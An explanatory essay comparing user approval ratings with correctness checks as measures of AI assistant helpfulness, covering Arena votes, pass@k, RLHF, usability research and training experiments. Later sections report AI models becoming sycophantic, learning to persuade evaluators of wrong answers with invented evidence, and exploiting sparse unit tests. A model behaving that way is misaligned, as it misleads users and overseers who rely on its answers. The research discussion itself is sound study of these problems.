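# What user approval reveals about an AI assistant's helpfulness that correctness checks miss

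## What approval ratings and correctness checks record

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions, write text and edit code at a user's request. Its developers need to tell whether a new version is better than the old one, and they need a signal to train it on. For both, they rely largely on approval ratings and correctness checks. An approval rating is a person's favourable or unfavourable judgement of an answer or a conversation, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. A correctness check is a test with a fixed pass/fail result, such as a match with a known answer or a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected output).

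Approval ratings and correctness checks often disagree, and people sometimes like wrong answers. One response is to rely on checks wherever they exist, but a pass/fail result doesn't record other things users care about, which include whether an answer is clear, keeps to the request, has a decent tone, comes in a usable form, and asks when something important is missing.

Users ultimately want a usefulness outcome, meaning a gain that can be observed separately from both the approval rating and the correctness check, such as work that didn't need redoing, time saved, an error caught or something learned. The dispute over approval is largely about whether it helps predict that gain once we know the answer is correct.

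### How people give approval

The easiest rating to collect is a thumbs up or down under each answer. The person using the assistant gives it in the middle of real work, with the conversation in view. Rating is optional, and most people skip it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in their sample produced about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which used another collection of chat logs, puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages, because people who have what they need often just leave. Thumbs therefore come from a small, self-selected slice of use and probably under-represent contented users.

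Researchers who want more detailed ratings ask for numerical scores. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants to talk with language models on topics of their own choosing. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the procedure. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw responses from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to avoid anchoring participants' judgement. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, and the participant rated two more responses at every turn. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, which removes length as a confounder but means we can learn little from the scores about long explanations or extensive edits.

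One person's 70 on a rating scale may be another's 50, which is a reason to ask people to choose between answers instead. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name where a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can vote at once or keep chatting until one model seems better, and can also press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, in conversations that averaged 1.3 turns.

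The last form covers a whole conversation. Anthropic asks users of Claude Code, its coding agent, "How is Claude doing this session?" According to the documentation, a response records only the rating. A session can include many edits, good and bad, and the rating does not show which ones the user had in mind.

Users usually rate an answer before they see the consequences of using it. Arena visitors can vote after reading an answer, without running the code or sending the email. Nam and colleagues make the related point that a developer can be annoyed by a correct response they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

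### From votes to scores

A heap of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking. Chiang and colleagues turn one into the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A gap of 0 means an even contest, a gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so the statistician sets one model's score to zero and measures the rest from there.

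Giving each model a single score relies on a strong assumption, that the odds between models multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The researchers favour the explanation that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters choose based on those details and the results are more one-sided. Correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard, but it matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the last one. Two correct patches to the same function are also near-copies, so votes between them may be more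 one-sided too, though Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesise that the effect extends to scores on individual answers.

### How a check decides

The simplest correctness check compares the assistant's final answer with a stored one. This works for arithmetic and multiple choice but works badly for code, because programmers can write the same function in many ways. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, which measures textual overlap with a reference solution. They used unit tests instead, and released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

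A correctness check relies on the judgement of the person who writes the tests, who does so in advance and need never read the answer. An answer must also pass every test to count as correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-task pilot on repairs to real software in which a coding agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully resolved only one task.

Language models choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For this reason Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. To estimate it they draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c answers that pass, and compute

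pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. Suppose that 3 answers out of 10 pass. Then pass@1 is 30%, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The published figure is the average over all problems.

The choice of k changes what pass@k measures. As *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, pass@1 reflects what a user meets in a single query. With a large k, the model gets credit if any one attempt succeeds, which is useful only if someone can identify the successful attempt. One model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample and 77.5% with a hundred, when unit tests were used to select the correct sample. A user without tests cannot select samples this way. The attempts must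 also be independent. Jiang and colleagues criticise benchmark code that applies the formula to the number of tests in one attempt instead of the number of attempts. Calculated that way, a single attempt that passes 4 out of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, although it has failed.

### What each measure trains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with a score for each answer instead of each assistant. Finally, the language model writes new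 answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People need not read these new answers, so the language model is trained towards predicted approval. Developers can also add other signals to the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs data from ChatGPT to the reward for an April 2025 update, then withdrew the update within days because of its sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candid judgement).

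Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same loop but replaces the reward model with a correctness check. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) define the reward as 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not, with unit tests used to check code. This signal is less noisy than human preference, but Liu and colleagues point out that it does not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style. There is some evidence that training on correctness does not automatically improve those qualities. Bhaskar and colleagues report that open models with mathematics-focused RLVR training scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of varied user requests marked against rubrics (written lists of criteria). However, a WildBench mark is itself a judgement of quality, so the result does not measure how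 much less useful those models were to their users.

### One request, four answers

In an invented example, a user's program has a function that reads dates written like 2025-04-03. It crashes on an order file with dates like 03/04/2025, and the user asks for a fix. The project's three unit tests check that the old format still works, that 25/12/2025 is read as 25 December, and that an empty cell raises an error. The user receives four replies.

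| Reply | What the user receives | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| The short patch | Three changed lines, marked in place, with two sentences on why the function crashed | Pass |
| The rewrite | Fifty changed lines, including neighbouring code that worked | Pass |
| The curt patch | The same three lines with no indication of where they go, under the words "Wrong format string. Use this." | Pass |
| The question | No code; it asks whether the file puts the day or the month first | Nothing to test yet |

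The three patches score the same on the correctness check, so RLVR would give them equal rewards and would not train the model to favour one over another. A benchmark that requires code would have to score the question as a failure or leave it out.

Suppose 100 people compare the short patch with the rewrite and 80 choose the short patch, while another 100 compare the short patch with the curt patch and 75 choose the short one. The Bradley-Terry gaps are 1.39 and 1.10, so the model predicts that the curt patch would beat the rewrite 57% of the time, though nobody has voted on that pair. The votes rank three answers that the tests scored equally, but they don't show the reasons for the ranking. Voters may have dreaded reviewing fifty lines, or they may just have preferred less to read.

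Five factors could affect those votes. Clarity, which the short patch has but the curt patch lacks, is how well an answer explains what it does and why. Scope is how much the assistant does relative to the request. The rewrite is a case of over-editing, which means changing more of a user's code or text than the request needs. Tone is how the answer addresses the user. Usability is whether the user can apply the answer as given; the curt patch contains the right lines, but the user has to find out where they belong. The fifth factor is whether the assistant asks a clarifying question to learn what the user wants before it answers or acts. A thumbs-down on the curt patch could be a complaint about its clarity, tone or usability, and the vote doesn't show which.

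### Unchecked and uncheckable

The tests in the example miss a lot, for two different reasons. All three patches read 03/04/2025 as 3 April. If the file came from an American supplier, that is wrong, but it causes no error because 3 April and 4 March are both valid dates. The only slashed date in the tests, 25/12/2025, has only one valid reading. Anyone who knew the supplier's convention could quickly add the missing test. This fault is unchecked, meaning that a fixed pass/fail test could catch it but nobody has written one.

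No test with a fixed result could determine in advance whether the two sentences of explanation would make sense to this particular user, because an explanation that suits one reader can confuse a second and bore a third.

A fair amount of code passes only because the tests don't check for its faults. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an enlarged set of tests for the HumanEval problems that lowered almost every pass@k figure, pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Unit tests may also miss security flaws. Jiang and colleagues added a scan for seven risky coding patterns and counted a program only if it passed its unit tests and scored at least 0.80 on the scan. The extra condition changed no agent's score over 240 generated programs. That is weak evidence of safety, since a program with one flagged pattern still met the threshold, but it shows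 how to turn a quality that unit tests ignore into a pass/fail result.

Correctness checks can capture some qualities only partly. A tester could cap a patch at ten changed lines, which would fail a fifty-line rewrite. But the right cap depends on the request, and a user who had just called the whole file a mess might have welcomed the rewrite. Similarly, a script can confirm that a reply contains an explanation, but not that anyone understood it.

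When people prefer one of two answers that both pass the correctness checks, what a developer should do depends on why they prefer it. If the votes reveal a fault that the checks didn't cover, the developer needs a better test. If the reason is something no test can check, somebody has to judge the answers, and the developer still has to decide who that should be and exactly what to ask them.

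## The case for keeping approval ratings

The three patches in the date example passed the same tests, but they would not have served the user equally well. The case for keeping approval ratings generalises from examples like this one:

1. Users benefit from qualities of an answer other than its correctness, such as clarity, scope and tone.
2. Correctness checks do not record those qualities.
3. Approval ratings respond to them.
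4. No other available signal records them as well.
5. So a developer who discards approval ratings loses information about how useful the assistant's answers are.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since both the rewrite and the curt patch leave the user with extra work.

Premise 2 holds only for qualities that nobody can turn into a test. Liu and colleagues list tone, politeness and creativity among the properties that are hard to capture in a single correct response. They add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so a developer can collect comparisons on qualities that nobody has defined.

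Premise 3 allows approval to depend on other things too, such as length or flattery. But approval must also depend on the same qualities that benefit users. If users benefited mainly from small, focused patches but voted mainly on tone, the first three premises would each be true of some quality, yet the votes would still be no guide to usefulness.

Suppose that 100 patches pass their tests and users keep 55 of them without rework. Users give a thumbs-up to 60 patches and keep 45 of those (75%), and they give a thumbs-down to the other 40 and keep 10 (25%). A developer who sees the ratings can predict which patches users will keep much better than one who sees only the test results. If users kept 55% of the patches in both groups, the ratings would add nothing. These figures are invented, and whether real ratings follow this pattern is an empirical question.

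Premise 4 is the easiest to deny because it compares approval with every alternative, so a single good alternative would refute it. A developer could ask a person or a model to score clarity and scope separately, or could check whether the user kept the code. Someone who trusts those signals more can accept the first three premises and still discard the ratings. The argument would also work with the weaker premise that ratings add something the alternatives leave out. This is easier to defend, but a developer would still need to show that what the ratings add justifies collecting them.

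The conclusion is also fairly modest, since a signal can be worth having without being a good training target. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward and was later withdrawn, illustrates this.

### Satisfaction in usability research

Usability researchers faced an older version of this question. If they had already measured whether people completed a task and how long it took, did they also need to ask how satisfied people were?

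The 1998 version of the international standard ISO 9241-11 divides usability into three parts. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals, efficiency is how much time and effort they spend, and satisfaction is how comfortable they are with the system and how they feel about it. Approval ratings are closest to satisfaction, and correctness checks correspond roughly to effectiveness, although they test the assistant's output rather than what the user achieved with it.

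If effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction rose and fell together, measuring one would be enough. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) describes conflicting evidence on whether they do. Nielsen and Levy compared 57 studies and found that in about three-quarters of them, users preferred the system they performed best with. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) found no correlation among the three in data from one experiment and a selection of conference papers, and recommended measuring them all.

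To get a larger sample, Hornbæk and Law requested the raw data from 386 studies published between 2003 and 2005 and got 73 usable datasets. They calculated the correlation (r) between each pair of measures, scored so that higher is always better. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts.

| Pair of measures | Studies | Average r | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
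| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | 0.247 | 6% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | 0.196 | 4% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | 0.164 | 3% |

On these figures, a researcher who knows how accurately people did their tasks can predict about 3% of the variation in how satisfied they were. The relationship is weak but fairly consistent, and effectiveness and satisfaction were positively correlated in 86% of the studies. In the studies that recorded both errors and preferences, people's error rate was about 13% with the interface they preferred and 18% with the one they didn't. Hornbæk and Law offer a "half empty" and a "half full" reading of their results. On the half-empty reading, reducing usability to a single score loses important information. Defenders of approval make a similar argument about pass/fail results.

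But a low correlation could mean either that satisfaction reflects parts of the experience that error counts leave out, or that it is mostly noise. Some evidence in the same datasets suggests that people were reporting a real reaction. Answers to different questions on the same satisfaction questionnaire tended to agree, with an average Cronbach's alpha (a measure of that agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 for standard questionnaires and 0.74 for ones the researchers had written themselves. Satisfaction scores also correlated at 0.49 with the preferences people stated.

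They were much worse at judging their own success. In six of the studies, participants estimated how accurate their work was. The correlation between their estimates and their actual accuracy averaged 0.22, ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If assistants' users are similar, their approval can't replace checking the answer, even if it is a good record of how they found the experience.

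In *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), Sauro and Lewis challenged the low figures. They used data from 90 usability tests, mostly run in industry, with 2,286 users doing tasks such as filing an expense report. The correlation between satisfaction and task completion averaged 0.51 when users rated their satisfaction after each task, and was 0.24 when they gave one rating at the end of the test. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers averaged the data. Averaging each user's results over all tasks in both cases gives 0.42 and 0.24, still a substantial gap.

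The timing matters for AI assistants because developers collect both kinds of rating. A thumbs-up on one answer resembles a rating after each task, while the session rating that Anthropic collects in Claude Code resembles the one at the end. We should therefore expect the thumbs-up to follow success more closely. But the more closely a rating follows success, the less it can add once we know the answer was correct. Even a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction unexplained by completion. That remainder includes any effect of clarity or tone, as well as noise.

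The kind of task probably also explains part of the disagreement. Sauro and Lewis looked mainly at tasks with an obvious end point, whereas Hornbæk and Law's sample included editing code and writing essays with computer support. People use AI assistants for both. Hornbæk and Law did not find weaker correlations for more complex tasks, but they did find them where researchers used more complex measures of success, such as the quality of the finished work.

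More than a decade later, *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) still reported both findings, weak correlations in published scientific studies and strong ones in industrial tests. *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* uses the statistical distinction between reflective and formative models. In a reflective model, the measures are signs of one underlying quality, so they should correlate strongly, and a researcher can drop one without losing much information. In a formative model, the measures are parts that together make up usability and may be independent, so dropping one leaves part of usability unmeasured. The argument for keeping approval ratings depends on something like the formative model being true of AI assistants, and the usability correlations vary too much to show that it is.

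### PARADISE and the price of success

A developer who measures success and satisfaction separately still has to decide how much success is worth relative to everything else. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to decide this for spoken dialogue systems, programs that handle spoken requests such as train enquiries.

Their example compares two train timetable systems. The first asks the caller to confirm each station, and takes 23 utterances to find an evening train from Turin to Milan. The second includes its guess in the next question, so the caller only has to correct it if it is wrong, and takes 10 utterances. An earlier evaluation had found that the first system completed more transactions but that its conversations were about twice as long. The evaluators could not tell whether the higher completion rate or the shorter conversations mattered more.

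PARADISE combines the two in one formula:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success and each cᵢ is a cost of the dialogue, such as the number of utterances, the time taken or the number of corrections. N rescales each measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that we can compare measures in different units. α is the weight on success, and wᵢ is the weight on each cost.

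To calculate κ, an evaluator compares the information that the caller and the system exchanged with a key containing the right values. For a train enquiry these are the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. The formula corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion expected to match by chance. In Walker and colleagues' illustration, chance agreement is 7.9%. The cautious system gets 79.5% of the values right, which gives a κ of 0.777, and the faster one gets 59% right, which gives 0.555.

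People carry out a set of tasks with the system and rate their satisfaction. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict those ratings from success and costs. A large α means that satisfaction depends heavily on success, while a cost with a weight near zero hardly affects it.

The weights on success and length can change which system ranks higher. Suppose the cautious system is one standard deviation above average on both, and the faster one is one standard deviation below average on both. If success has a weight of 0.5 and length is subtracted with a weight of 0.3, the cautious system scores 0.2 and the faster one −0.2. If users mind length more and its weight is 0.6, the scores become −0.1 and 0.1, so the faster system ranks higher. The success rates and lengths are the same in both cases, so we need the satisfaction ratings to tell which system is better.

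Walker and colleagues used hypothetical data throughout, so their paper doesn't measure how much real users' satisfaction depends on task success. It is only a precedent for the reasoning behind approval ratings. The method also treats satisfaction as the outside standard of usability. If users are satisfied for bad reasons, such as an unfounded belief that they got the right train, the regression will build that mistake into the weights.

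PARADISE also suggests an objection to premise 4, that no other signal records these qualities as well. Once developers have the weights, they can score a new system from its success rate and costs alone, so they could collect ratings once to learn what users care about and then do without them. This works if someone can list the relevant costs in advance and count them, which is easy enough for train enquiries but much harder for an assistant that fixes code in one conversation and drafts a difficult email in the next. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, praises the framework but concludes that sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it to assess effectively, and that evaluators now use it much less.

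A reward model doesn't need a list of specific drawbacks to measure, because it works from the text of the answer. But a developer can't see how much weight it gives to brevity relative to success, as they could with regression weights.

### Training on checks and on predicted approval

If correctness checks miss qualities that approval ratings capture, models trained only on those checks should do worse at open-ended conversation. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their models, trained with a reward model, beat several well-known maths-trained models by 10 to 25 points on average across chat and creative-writing benchmarks. But different teams trained those models differently, so the gap could have many causes.

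Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained copies of one small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the type of prompt and the reward. The prompts were competition maths problems, general questions with known answers (mostly from science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a correctness check on the final answer or a reward model that scored the whole response without access to the known answer.

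They then tested each version on maths (MATH500), code (HumanEval) and two conversation benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older version of GPT-4, on 500 harder prompts. All scores are percentages.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
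|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Correctness check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| General questions | Correctness check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| General questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on correctness clearly helps conversation, but only up to a point, and more checkable questions don't seem to help beyond that. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a correctness check on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. The chat-trained model scored about twice that while roughly matching the others on MATH500 and HumanEval. It did a little worse on MBPP, a second set of programming problems, scoring 56.4 against 61.1 for the model trained on maths with a check.

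The comparison between 61.2 and 29.9 changes both the prompts and the reward, so we learn more about the reward itself by holding the prompts fixed. On maths prompts, switching from the correctness check to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. The 1.6-point gain may well be chance, since Yin and colleagues repeated one training run with a different random seed and saw differences of up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks. On general questions, the same switch added 12.7 and 7.8 points respectively. A plausible reason for the larger gains is that answers to a maths problem differ mainly in whether they are right, while answers to a general question can also be better or worse explained.

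The rest of the gain came from the chat prompts, which have no known answer to check against. This shows that approval lets developers train on requests that checks can't cover. It is weaker evidence that approval adds something once an answer has passed a check. The comparison on general questions tests that claim more directly, and the effect there is smaller.

The pattern also held for two other models. The chat-trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2, while the better of the two versions trained on checks scored 35.6. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 20.8 and rose to 23.3 after training on checks and to 35.1 after training on chat. All of these models are small and answered single requests without extended reasoning. Yin and colleagues did not test long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

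The judge was another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, not a person, which weakens the inference considerably. The reward model was trained to predict preferences, so it may favour the same superficial features as the judge, such as length and formatting. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model's median answer was 729 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with around 440 for the models trained on checks. When Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the maths-and-check model by 77.0 to 62.8. They also tried a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which put the models in the same order, but the lead fell from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The ordering therefore looks fairly secure for these judges, but the size of the advantage depends a lot on the judge.

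A bigger problem is that a model judge can, at best, predict what people would approve of. We would expect training on predicted approval to raise another model's estimate of approval. The result is good evidence that correctness checks miss something that affects reward models' scores, but it doesn't show that anyone found the chat-trained model's answers more useful, because no user had a task to finish.

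If a developer wants both signals, the order of training seems to matter. Yin and colleagues trained one model on maths with a correctness check and then on chat with the reward model. It reached 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, slightly better than any single-stage model in the table, though it had twice as much training. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 48.8, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone.

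## The case for relying on correctness checks

A developer can accept that correctness checks miss clarity, scope and tone and still rely on them, because a check measures one thing reliably. An approval rating combines many things in unknown proportions.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about his own training runs, Verma (2026) says to "make the task verifiable if you possibly can". A program takes very little compute to run, always gives the same answer the same score, and isn't affected by flattery. The developer also knows exactly what the reward is, so they can work out what the model was learning to do when training goes wrong. Verma accepts that programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness and leaves that to reward models. The dispute is therefore about tasks like the date fix, where a check exists and the developer has to decide whether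 approval should count as well.

### What else a rating records

The votes in the date example didn't show why people preferred the short patch to the rewrite. People who favour checks think this is a serious problem, because some possible reasons have little to do with quality.

Length is one thing that can make an answer look more helpful than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this "verbosity bias" among the common errors in preference data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case where the bias affected training. A model trained with a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write long answers of lower quality.

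Confidence can also win approval for a wrong answer. The textbook warns that people may prefer a fluent wrong answer, and Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved assertive but flawed answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters also penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so a model learns to assert things it should hedge. The paper argues for this effect rather than measuring it, but it is plausible for users who rate an answer before trying it.

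Headings and bullet points may work in a similar way, by making an answer look well organised. Adjusting for length and formatting made little difference to Yin and colleagues' Arena-Hard results, but their judge was a language model, and people may react differently.

It is also hard to remove these biases without removing something useful. The short patch is longer than the curt patch because it includes two sentences of explanation. A developer who penalises length penalises those sentences as well as padding.

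Another complaint is that ratings are unstable. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of developers' evaluations in existing readability datasets contradicted one another. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text and the experimenter then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many votes on unfamiliar text reflect weak preferences. It doesn't prove that the participants had no preference, since they may have forgotten a choice they cared little about.

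Random inconsistency is manageable because it averages out over enough votes. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models, and had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of them to halve the reward signal. Worryingly, the standard accuracy measure hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the damage.

Systematic inconsistency doesn't average out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness is a contested judgement, and votes between two patches may well be more consistent, but a developer can't assume that more votes will fix the problem.

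### How training can raise approval alone

A biased rating is a nuisance when developers use it only to compare models. It does more damage as a training target. Wen and colleagues explain why by separating what developers really want, such as a correct program, from what people approve of and from what the reward model predicts they will approve of. The process then goes as follows:

1. People judging a difficult answer in limited time rely partly on cues, such as a confident tone or a detailed argument. The cues are often reasonable, because good answers tend to have them.
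2. The reward model learns the cues, since they help it to predict approval.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including answers that have the cues without the quality that used to go with them.
4. People judge the new answers using the same cues, so their approval rises even if the answers are no better.

If the model fooled only the reward model, developers could discover this by asking people. But asking people won't help if they share the reward model's weaknesses.

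Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formal account of the third step. Their main interest is agreement with users' false beliefs, but the result applies to any trait of an answer. RLHF tries to maximise reward without moving too far from the starting model. The ideal solution gives each answer y a new probability:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β × reward of y)

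Here β is how strongly training pushes towards high reward. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to some question contain padding, which makes them no better or worse, and that the reward model scores every padded answer one point higher. With β = 1, the share of padded answers rises from 20% to 40%. With β = 2 it reaches 65%, and with β = 3 it reaches 83%. The average reward rises too, even though the answers are no more useful.

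For a trait g that an answer either has or lacks, the general rule is

change in the share of answers with g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise together, and both it and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to get higher values of e^(β × reward). Under weak pressure, this just means a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, so a trait can spread even if answers that have it score worse on average.

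However, the formula applies to good traits as well as bad ones. If the reward model scores clear explanations higher, training will make them more common in the same way. The case against approval also depends on the claim that training increases misleading cues more than it increases real qualities.

There is some reason to expect training on user approval to increase padding more than correctness on hard tasks. Shapira and colleagues show that how much training changes a trait depends partly on how mixed the starting model's answers are, and that the change is close to zero if nearly all of them have the trait or nearly all lack it. A model can pad its answer to any question, but it may almost never solve a hard problem, so training has few correct answers to reinforce. On easy problems, most answers are correct and differ mainly in the quality of their explanations, so the same reasoning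 favours training on approval.

The formula covers correctness checks too, since a pass is also a reward. Training on a check will make whatever helps an answer pass more common, including any trick that exploits a gap in the tests. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a check that rewards a bad answer, which has been specified wrongly, from a reward model that favours agreement, which may accurately record what people voted for.

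### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, the model read long stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and answered questions about them by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The other task used programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

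For the story task, they trained one version with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They didn't have enough human judgements of code to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available unit tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had judged programs by writing a couple of simple tests.

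The evaluators were 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. "Approval" here means an evaluator was more than 50% confident that the output was correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
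|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and evaluators didn't become careless. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the story task, the trained models argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence. On the programming task, incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

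The programming result is odd evidence against approval, because the training reward was a correctness check that used very few tests and stood in for human judgement. It is at least as much evidence against training on too few tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on the full measure of correctness, correctness improved and the models misled people much less often. This supports using good checks over either approval or bad checks.

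### Did the result hold up?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. In the story task, the software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model being trained usually couldn't find it. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it couldn't have identified the right answer without the story.

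They reran the version that used Arena votes, but gave both models the full story. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had ended at about 50%. So with enough information, training on predicted approval made the model much more accurate.

The rerun by Chandna and colleagues leaves some questions open. When they restored the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern must therefore have depended partly on the older model or the prompting. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have found the new model's remaining errors more convincing. For the programming task, they found that the software cut off roughly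 a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real people can't check a long article in a few minutes. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since users often judge answers they can't verify. But the missing text in the model's own input is harder to defend as realistic, because most developers would treat it as a bug.

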